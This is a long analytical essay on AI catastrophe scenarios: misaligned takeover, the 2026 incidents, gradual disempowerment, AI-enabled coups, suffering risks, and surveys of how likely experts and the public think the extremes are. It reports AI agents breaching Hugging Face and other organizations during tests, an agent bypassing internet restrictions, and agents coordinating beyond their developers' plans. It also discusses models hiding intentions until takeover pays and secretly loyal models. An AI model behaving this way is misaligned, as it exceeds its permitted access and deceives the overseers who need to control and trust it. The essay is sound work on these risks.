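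### Whether an AI with odd goals would kill everyone

An AI with goals nobody intended could still leave people alone, because sparing them might require almost none of its resources. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that spread through the solar system could leave that light to humans and keep practically everything else.

Yudkowsky answered this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He compared asking a superintelligence to spare Earth's sunlight to asking a man worth $170 billion for $77, about the same share of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. The man would never miss the money, but that alone wouldn't make him hand it over. He might if he cared even slightly about the person asking, so the disagreement is about whether an AI would care a little about humans or not at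 all.

Companies train AI on human writing and then train it further to be helpful, so some concern for people could survive even if much of the training went wrong. *AI 2027* assumes that almost none does, though it acknowledges that experts disagree about what goals such systems would have. Yet the AI in its scenario scans its victims' brains and stores the copies for study or possible revival, which suggests some interest in people. A slight concern for humans might still not be enough to protect them. An AI could keep a few people alive in conditions that it chose, or decide that humans were too dangerous to leave free.

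Carlsmith thinks some people are wrong to hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is right and do it. If engineers build an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing. Understanding what people mean by "good" won't make it start trying to win, or to reduce poverty.

### Physical obstacles

An AI that killed everyone too early would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips. Carlsmith lists many other obstacles. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, new technology needs laboratories and experiments, and large projects are hard to hide. An AI that outperforms any individual person may still be weaker than large organizations that have their own AI.

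*AI 2027* avoids most of these obstacles by having humans build what the AI needs, but its timetable is very tight. At the end of 2028, its factories make a million robots a month. By mid-2030 they would make about 32 million more if output doubled every year, or about 270 million more if it doubled every three months. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, though the AI wouldn't have to replace them all, because robots can work all night and an economy without people doesn't need schools or restaurants. Still, factories would have to multiply extraordinarily fast to cover large parts of the ocean by early 2030, as they do in the story.

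Building the robots more slowly wouldn't necessarily save anyone. If it took 15 years instead of two, an AI that people trusted could wait. The delay would help only if people used it to discover that they shouldn't trust the AI.

### Whether people would correct the problem in time

Carlsmith thinks people might well do so. He expects smaller failures first, such as AI systems stealing money or taking over infrastructure, and thinks each could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. People have restrained technologies before. Nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and scientists don't clone humans even though cloning might be possible. Mallaby gives a more recent example. The UK's AI Security Institute found a phrase that unlocked forbidden behaviour in every leading model, and the companies fixed the fault.

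Yudkowsky and Soares reply that fixing weak systems doesn't prepare anyone for the first system strong enough to defeat humanity. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive a failure with that system to learn from it. A method that had worked on every earlier model would have to work the first time on a model that was more capable and perhaps better at recognizing tests.

How much this matters depends on how abruptly AI improves. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, lessons from one should mostly apply to the next, and slightly older AI systems can help monitor the new one. In *AI 2027*, years of progress happen within weeks and nobody can keep up. Carlsmith describes two other ways correction could fail even if progress were slow. Safer systems may be more expensive or less capable, so careful companies lose to careless ones. And a misaligned system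 may behave well for years because seizing power isn't yet worth the risk.

### Doubts about superintelligence itself

Many sceptics don't expect AI to get that far soon. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) calls *AI 2027* "way off" and predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary will have happened. The deadline is more than a year away, but the prediction about self-improvement already looks doubtful if Amodei is right about the 2026 speed-up.

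eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, dismisses the direst scenarios as speculative fiction that distracts from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. It also mentions critics who fear that dramatic timelines could make people fatalistic or encourage governments to race. A story that frightens officials about China could help cause the race it describes, which would be a good reason to be careful about publishing it, but not a reason to think it false.

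The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving by a particular year, so doubts about dates do little to weaken it. To refute it, a sceptic would have to show that nobody will ever build superintelligence, or that it would be less powerful than the book assumes. It is hard to argue that human brains are the best minds physics allows, but easier to argue that extra intelligence brings less power than the book assumes, because of the same limits that could slow medical progress. An AI with those limits could still be very dangerous, but its victory over humanity would be much less certain.

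### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the research organization METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

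These incidents support the claim that training doesn't reliably produce the behavior developers want, since nobody at either company wanted its models to attack outsiders. The incidents also show that large numbers of agents can cooperate in ways their developers didn't plan, which many people would have called science fiction when *AI 2027* came out.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI wants power. METR thought that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. That resembles Agent-4's drive to succeed at tasks, but not its long-term plan to replace its makers. Both companies had also given the models hacking tasks, so the attacks partly reflect mistakes in how people set up the tests. None of the models was close to being able to defeat humanity, so the incidents provide almost no evidence about whether a superintelligence would win.

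A British government test gives some reason to think the problem isn't going away as models improve. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some of its safeguards off, completed unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model. But the tests counted completed attacks, so greater skill, rather than a greater tendency to attack, may explain some of the increase.

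As Carlsmith had expected, people detected the real attacks and responded, though not quickly. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI then paused some of its training and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September another agent bypassed its internet restrictions and the company paused training again, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

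## Worst cases in which humans survive

People could survive the arrival of advanced AI and still lose nearly everything they hoped for. They might have no influence over their own future, or live under a dictatorship that never ends. Some writers also worry about suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. These outcomes don't require an AI to attack anyone, and some could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

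Boaz Barak, co-author of *Five Worlds of AI*, works at Harvard and OpenAI but writes about the dangers in a personal capacity. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he says AI will probably turn out very well. If it goes badly, he thinks the cause could be catastrophic misuse, misaligned AI, a few people gaining too much power, or authoritarian countries overtaking democracies. His guess is a "hot mess" in which several smaller problems combine. He doesn't discuss suffering on a vast scale.

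### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of civilization without any AI seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that none of these systems can run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

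Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Farmers and baristas supply coffee because other people want it and have wages to spend on it. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages disappear, and people lose their say over what the economy produces unless they get money some other way. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and workers moved to more complex ones, but AI may do the complex ones too. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages in the early years would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

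Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this need encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. The need is weaker in countries that live off oil, which political scientists call rentier states. Their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived off taxes on datacentres would be in a similar position. If it also had AI police and soldiers, it could stop a protest before it grew, and people could no longer turn to revolution as a last resort.

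The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could spread even if it ruined every human who believed it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises this point in particular.

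One example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little damage, but it shows that a pattern can spread because it is easy for machines to copy.

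### How people might hand over control

Competition could push companies into this without anyone planning it. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who leads the company's Strategic Futures team, imagines a business whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than rivals that keep people involved. Its human managers only slow it down, so they have a strong reason to stop managing. If companies everywhere did the same, markets might come to serve machines as much as people. Ball thinks many people in the industry quietly expect something like this, and he opposes it. The essay gives his own views, not necessarily OpenAI's.

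*Machine organizations* describes how the change might look from inside an AI company. The chief executive keeps his title and attends important meetings, but an AI handles almost all his planning and correspondence with staff. Employees work from the beach and approve what the AI produces without seriously checking it, because they would be more likely to add mistakes than to fix them. Nobody outside can see the change. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic openly intend AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, which will leave people with less oversight of it.

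People could grow richer throughout this process. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times larger, but 80% of all income goes to AI-run companies that spend it on more AI. People used to receive all the income and now receive a fifth of a total ten times as large, so their income has doubled. Yet if people and companies spend the same share of their income on land, people can now afford only a fifth of the land. If people received only 5% of this larger economy's income, they would have half as much as at the start.

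Kulveit and colleagues think that humans losing their influence would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell. In their harsher version, people can't afford food or energy, and the process could end in extinction. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi argues that humans probably wouldn't survive disempowerment for long.

### Whether owners, voters or AI would push back

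The best objection to the economic part of the argument is that the 80% in the example has to belong to somebody. AI companies have human shareholders, who would presumably want to spend the profits on themselves at some point. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a company that keeps humans in charge will lose to one that doesn't. Owners may also be unable to follow what their companies are doing. But a shareholder who takes out dividends can fall behind without becoming poor, let alone losing everything. The objection applies much less to people who own no shares.

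Those people would have to rely on their votes. Barak thinks a "permanent underclass" couldn't last in a country that stayed democratic. Few politicians in either American party are committed to free markets on principle, and voters on both sides dislike AI, so a government would have to act if AI hurt most voters. Pensioners are an encouraging example. Most no longer work and none fight, but governments spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger people love them and expect to grow old.

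Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution only moves the problem, because citizens who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer needs them. Norway has become rich from oil and is still a democracy, which suggests that this dependence needn't end democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army. No country has yet tested what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens at all.

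AI itself might also help. An adviser that was truly on its user's side would warn them that they were losing influence. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one reader disputed the claim that nobody would know what to do even if technical alignment succeeded, and pointed to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Corrigibility would let people take power back, but only if they wanted to. A manager might learn from an honest AI that checking the AI's work will bankrupt the company, and that everyone will lose control if no company checks. One company can't act on the second warning by itself, so companies would need a common rule. AI could help them negotiate one but not force them to accept it.

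*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. A war, a financial crash or a public revolt against AI could stop it. An interruption might give people time to write better rules, though governments in a crisis often give themselves more power instead.

Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that AI would remove one of the main pressures on institutions to serve people. Their claim that votes, property and law would all fail as a result is less convincing, because these have sometimes protected people whom nobody needed. The danger seems greatest in countries where these protections are already weak.

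### Dictatorship without the cooperation of the ruled

Nobody intends gradual disempowerment, but someone could use AI to take power on purpose. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, might do it. They argue that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders, and that any of these people can refuse. AI that was better than top human experts at strategy, hacking and designing weapons could replace these people.

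Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 20, the chance rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%. The real difference would be smaller, because soldiers watch what other soldiers do and a coup can survive some refusals, but it would still be large.

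Forethought, the research organization that published the report, thinks heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to plot a coup, and that they could succeed even in established democracies. A leader could commission an AI workforce that was loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would be hard to detect and might stay hidden until the army was using the model. Or a few officials could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to gain more power until they were ready to stage a coup.

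Barak has a less dramatic worry, which he calls a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", after the American tax authority. If a president told human tax officials to go after political opponents, some would leak the order or resign, but AI officials might do neither. Lawmakers didn't anticipate such officials, or AI that can watch everyone and identify anonymous writers, when they wrote the laws that limit governments. Barak adds that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI, so they may not be able to keep up.

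### Why such a regime might last

Dictatorships have usually ended in one of a few ways, and AI could make most of them less likely.

| What ends a dictatorship | How AI could prevent it |
|---|---|
| The ruler dies and successors fight over power | AI officials keep following the dead ruler's instructions |
| Generals or ministers turn against the ruler | The ruler needs fewer of them, and AI watches the rest |
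| Crowds fill the streets | AI finds the organizers early, and AI police don't refuse orders |
| The economy fails | AI workers keep producing, however badly the regime treats people |
| Another country defeats it | AI helps only if it makes the regime strong enough to deter an attack |

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman concluded that an institution built on AI could plausibly pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift because people die and their successors want different things, whereas an AI could store its instructions exactly and its copies could check one another for errors.

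But a stable regime isn't necessarily permanent. If a dictatorship has a 5% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a century is about 0.6%. Cutting the annual risk to 0.1% raises that to about 90%, but the chance of lasting a thousand years is still only 37%. To last forever, a regime would have to keep reducing its annual risk toward zero.

Other countries are probably the biggest obstacle. They would have AI too, and a dictator would have to compete with them and perhaps fight them. A permanent world dictatorship is therefore much less likely than a long one in a single country, because it would require a lead big enough to defeat everyone else. That would be little comfort to people inside that country, though. North Korea's dictatorship has lasted since 1948 alongside many stronger and freer states, even though its rulers have had to rely on human guards.

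### Whether AI would refuse to help

Developers could try to build AI that won't take part in a coup. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, has a section on avoiding dangerous concentrations of power. Barak shares the aim but thinks that relying on an AI's character to achieve it "is doomed to fail". A soldier can go home, talk to neighbours and read the news, whereas an AI in a secret military facility knows only what its users show it and may not be able to tell a coup from a lawful operation. Armies will also insist on systems that follow orders predictably. Barak wouldn't want an AI to leak state secrets on its own judgement either, even though he thinks Edward Snowden's leaks were good for civil liberties.

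He would rather give powerful AI to the people who watch the government, including legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens. Officials can't hide wrongdoing from an AI by burying it in documents. An AI monitor could also see more secrets than any human inspector, because its operators could erase its memory afterwards. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups, and they want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

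Most of these measures would make a coup harder, but the people who would have to adopt them include the heads of state and company bosses whom Forethought considers most likely to attempt one. The measures are therefore more useful if they come early, before leaders know whether they or their rivals would benefit from a loophole.

A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a plotter who uses AI to seize power makes it very easy for a misaligned AI to take that power for itself. The plotter has to trust the AI and has few people left who could control it. This risk might deter an ambitious general more than any law would.

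### How preventing one disaster could cause another

Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, writes that no amount of scientific discovery or economic growth would be worth the long-run loss of individual autonomy. But protecting human control could require a lot of power. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a hostile account of his Harvard lecture, reports that he suggested restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalizing the industry. The writer objects that this would create a monopoly of a few companies at taxpayers' expense. Ball seems to see the danger, since his own post says that law should empower individuals and small organizations where possible. Even so, a government that kept dangerous AI from everyone else would probably become more powerful itself.

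Barak thinks the same conflict runs through most AI policy. Restricting the best models keeps them from terrorists but leaves them with governments and a few companies. Sharing them widely does the reverse. He prefers narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks, and his example of a hot mess shows what he fears from broader ones:

1. People blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the building of datacentres.
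2. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their richest customers and inequality grows.
3. Terrorists use AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage.
4. The American government panics and stops the public from using new models, which leaves them to AI companies and the security services.
5. China starts its own secret programme, and each country fears the other.
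6. One of them believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

Barak offers the story only as a rough outline, but each step is an understandable reaction to the one before, and nobody in it wants a war. The story also shows why a country's safety measures can frighten its rivals. China can't tell from outside whether America has locked its models away to protect the public or to get ahead.

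### Suffering on a vast scale

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) is about futures that contain far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. They call the danger of such a future a suffering risk, or s-risk. Humans might survive in such a future, and the victims needn't be human. They could be animals or, if software can be conscious, digital minds, which computers could create in enormous numbers. There could be many more victims if humans or AI settled other planets.

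A future like this would need beings that can suffer and somebody powerful who either doesn't care whether they suffer or wants them to. In *S-risks: An introduction* (2017), Tobias Baumann distinguishes suffering that people or AI systems cause as a by-product from suffering they cause deliberately. Factory farming is the usual example of suffering as a by-product. Almost nobody wants animals to suffer, but people want cheap meat, and they now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for it. Similarly, a superintelligence might simulate huge numbers of minds to test its plans, without caring what they felt.

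Deliberate suffering could come from a cruel ruler with the kind of lasting power described above. Althaus and Baumann wrote in 2020 about the danger of sadistic or psychopathic people gaining control of advanced technology. Deliberate suffering could also come from threats. If one AI system cares about people and its rival doesn't, the rival could threaten to torture people unless it gets its way, and might carry out the threat to make later ones believable.

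Developers might also get alignment almost right. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has little reason to create minds, but one whose goals include creating minds and are wrong in some detail might create a great many miserable ones. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a harmless example from OpenAI, in which a bug reversed the sign of a model's reward before it was trained overnight. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low marks, so by morning the model wrote nothing else. A model with a random goal would have produced gibberish, but this one produced what the raters most disliked because its reward was based on their preferences.

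People who study s-risks don't generally claim that the worst of them are likely. Hardly anyone values suffering for its own sake, and a very advanced civilization could probably get whatever it wanted without causing any, much as laboratories may one day grow meat without animals. Nobody knows whether software can suffer, either. These researchers still think the subject deserves attention because the harm would be so large and very few people work on preventing it.

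The obvious objection is that this reasoning could justify almost anything, because even a made-up probability will outweigh every ordinary problem when multiplied by a large enough disaster. S-risk researchers can reply that their fears have a precedent in factory farming, which combined new technology with indifference and grew to an immense size within a century. Much of what they recommend, such as keeping cruel people out of power and teaching AI systems to avoid conflicts, would also be worth doing for other reasons. This is a good defence of the practical work, but the probabilities are still guesses.

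### Whether anything is worse than extinction

People who consider vast suffering worse than extinction usually point out that a dead planet contains neither happiness nor pain. A future full of torture is worse than nothing for those who live in it, just as most people would choose a quick death over endless agony. Many s-risk researchers also think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and some think that no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering.

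How much this matters for priorities can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance and vast suffering has a 0.1% chance, and that preventing either would lead to a very good future. Give the good future a value of 1, extinction 0 and vast suffering −V. Then:

value of preventing extinction = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

value of preventing vast suffering = 0.001 × (1 + V)

The two are equal when V is 99. Someone who thinks the suffering would be about as bad as the good future would be good should worry mainly about extinction, while someone who thinks it would be a thousand times as bad should worry mainly about suffering, even though extinction is a hundred times as likely. These two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about which outcome to worry about more.

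It is harder to argue that disempowerment or dictatorship is worse than extinction. Most people who lived under the cruellest regimes in history wanted to go on living. But someone who cares mainly about what humanity could have become may see little difference between extinction and a comfortable future in which people never decide anything important again. Barak says that a future under the control of AI or a few unelected people would not be good "even if we are materially well off", but he does not say that extinction would be better.

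Survivors can also recover. A regime that looks permanent may have a weakness nobody has noticed, and people who have lost influence may find a way to regain it, whereas extinction is permanent. That is a strong reason to prefer almost any form of survival, but it doesn't settle the case of vast suffering, because the victims would keep suffering until any recovery came. S-risk researchers nevertheless generally oppose any attempt to make extinction more likely. Most people want humanity to survive, and they would support some other ways of making a terrible future less likely.

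## How likely researchers and the public think the extremes are

Several organizations have asked large numbers of people to guess the probability of extinction or utopia, which nobody can measure. Most survey respondents just give a number, whereas Carlsmith built his estimate premise by premise. Their answers depend a good deal on who they are and how they understand the question.

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. This is the longest-running survey of AI researchers, and its latest results appear in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

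### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

AI Impacts asks researchers to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers then divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity in the long run. The example of an extremely good effect is rapid growth in human flourishing, and the example of an extremely bad one is human extinction. These are the answers from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which 738 researchers took:

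| Effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 24% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 14% |

The median is the middle answer and the mean is the average. They differ so much because a minority of researchers give very high numbers. Suppose five researchers give the worst outcome 0%, 1%, 5%, 14% and 50%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 14%, as in the table. Without the last researcher, the mean would fall to 5%. The median describes a typical researcher better, but it would stay at 5% even if the most worried one raised their answer from 50% to 99%. Medians don't have to add up to 100%, and the ones in the table add up to only 60%.

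Researchers thought the best outcome was more likely than the worst on either measure. The median for the worst outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

### Asking about extinction directly

AI Impacts asks researchers how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In its latest survey, from December 2024, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts published these results only in September 2026, so they don't reflect events after the survey, such as the attack on Hugging Face. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% from the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

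The median doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median that much.

The most worried quarter of researchers account for at least half of the mean. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the 2024 answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. For the mean to reach 18%, the top quarter must have averaged between 37% and 62%. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is hard to dispute when answers range from about zero to 100%.

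Asking about extinction directly doesn't change the answers much. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the question: the general one above, one only about people failing to control AI, or one only about the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for one of the narrower versions. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so these medians are inconsistent as probabilities, but they fit with people giving rough guesses.

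Other changes of wording affect the answers far more. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Those people's extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than estimates given without these changes. AI Impacts doubts that the researchers it surveyed mean such a tiny probability, since anyone who did would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a reasonable defence of the 5%, but the finding still suggests that many people don't have a stable number in mind.

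The same problem affects dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, researchers gave 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain.

AI Impacts also admits that it can't tell how much of the 18% refers to extinction. A researcher who expects everyone to die could give the same answer as one who expects people to live comfortably but have no power.

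### Who answers

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in 2024 and heard back from 2,052 people, or about 10%. It then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. With so few responses, worried researchers could be heavily overrepresented. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might have had an alarmist bias.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to estimate the size of this problem in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, supposing that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance. On Christiano's assumption, the true share among researchers would be about 26%, which is half the reported figure but still a substantial minority of the field.

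AI Impacts thinks the bias is much smaller. Its invitations don't mention risk, it pays people $50 to take part, and about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the median, but weaker evidence about the mean, which a few very worried people can raise.

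Some of the bias may run in the other direction, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia answered less often and gave higher probabilities of extinction. Leading AI companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find people to survey, so it probably hears from too few of their staff. Nobody knows how much including more of them would change the result.

Self-selected audiences can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked almost the same question of people attending an event about AI risk at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. Interviews with AI company staff have a similar problem. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. In one, Geoffrey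 Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. Palisade says it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

Another objection is that being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on the world. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. But in AI Impacts' surveys, researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher probabilities. They may have done so because they were already worried, so the surveys don't show that learning more would change anyone's mind.

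### Forecasters and other expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute questions experts, the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that one of the institute's earlier tournaments produced an estimate of about 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. This is well below the 10% median in AI Impacts' latest survey, but the tournament estimate covered only this century and excluded disempowerment, so it should be lower even if both groups held the same views.

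The institute has also asked experts how much AI will matter. The median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). This forecast is compatible with either a very good future or a very bad one.

Another result from the Forecasting Research Institute shows how easily a percentage can mislead. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked its panel which scenario would be closest to reality. It first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. After criticism, it corrected this to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have answered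 25%.

In June 2026, researchers at MIT published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined catastrophe broadly, which helps explain why these odds sound much worse than the other estimates. It counted more than a million deaths, damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilization, or losses of over $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause.

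When the experts chose their three biggest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey also worried more about misuse than about AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio reports that 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can still worry more about a harm they think is almost certain.

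In a smaller survey from October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AI's long-term effect on humanity, without asking for probabilities. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected a very or fairly good effect and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. These results don't contradict AI Impacts' higher figures, because a researcher who sees a 20% chance of disaster and an 80% chance of a good future would probably tell Cybernews to expect a good future.

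### What Americans expect

Polls of the American public produce larger numbers, partly because pollsters rarely ask for a probability. In October 2025, YouGov, polling for Yahoo News, asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Public First, polling online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the detailed answers. In October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked about extinction as one of several risks, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

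| Poll | Answers counted | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico/Public First | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| Politico/Public First | The risk is significant, or destruction is almost certain | 37% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

Politico summarized its result as 63% of Americans saying that AI could destroy humanity one day, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That is accurate, but 26 of the 63 percentage points come from people who chose "moderate", which may have meant 5% to some of them and 50% to others. The 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity hold a much more extreme view than most AI researchers.

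The timing of Politico's poll probably raised its figure. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic a few days earlier with a public warning about extinction, and Amodei had published his call to slow down the day before the poll began. But news from that month can't explain why more than half of Americans had given YouGov a similar answer nearly a year before.

Not everyone who fears extinction from AI wants to pause its development. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% favoured continuing. At least 15% of Americans must therefore see a moderate or greater risk to humanity without supporting a pause.

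Answers about AI's overall effect depend just as much on how the question is worded. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative effect and 11% a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were unsure or didn't answer. Only 2% of people in the ABC poll called AI extremely good for society, compared with 17% who called it extremely bad.

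Most Americans still think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, but most also worry that AI models will harm people on their own, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports a September 2026 YouGov poll of 2,051 adults. In the ABC poll, 34% saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, about as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Neither result measures how many people expect anything like Amodei's century of medical progress in a decade.

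According to Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2025, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the figures were 37% and 18%. Pew also found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts surveyed had written papers or given talks for AI conferences, so they know more about AI than most people but also have careers that depend on it.

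### Differences between countries

Only Australians and Indians are more nervous about AI than Americans, according to PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing*, which summarizes a Stanford University report. People in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore are the most optimistic. Americans also have the least trust in their own government to regulate AI, which may explain some of their unease.

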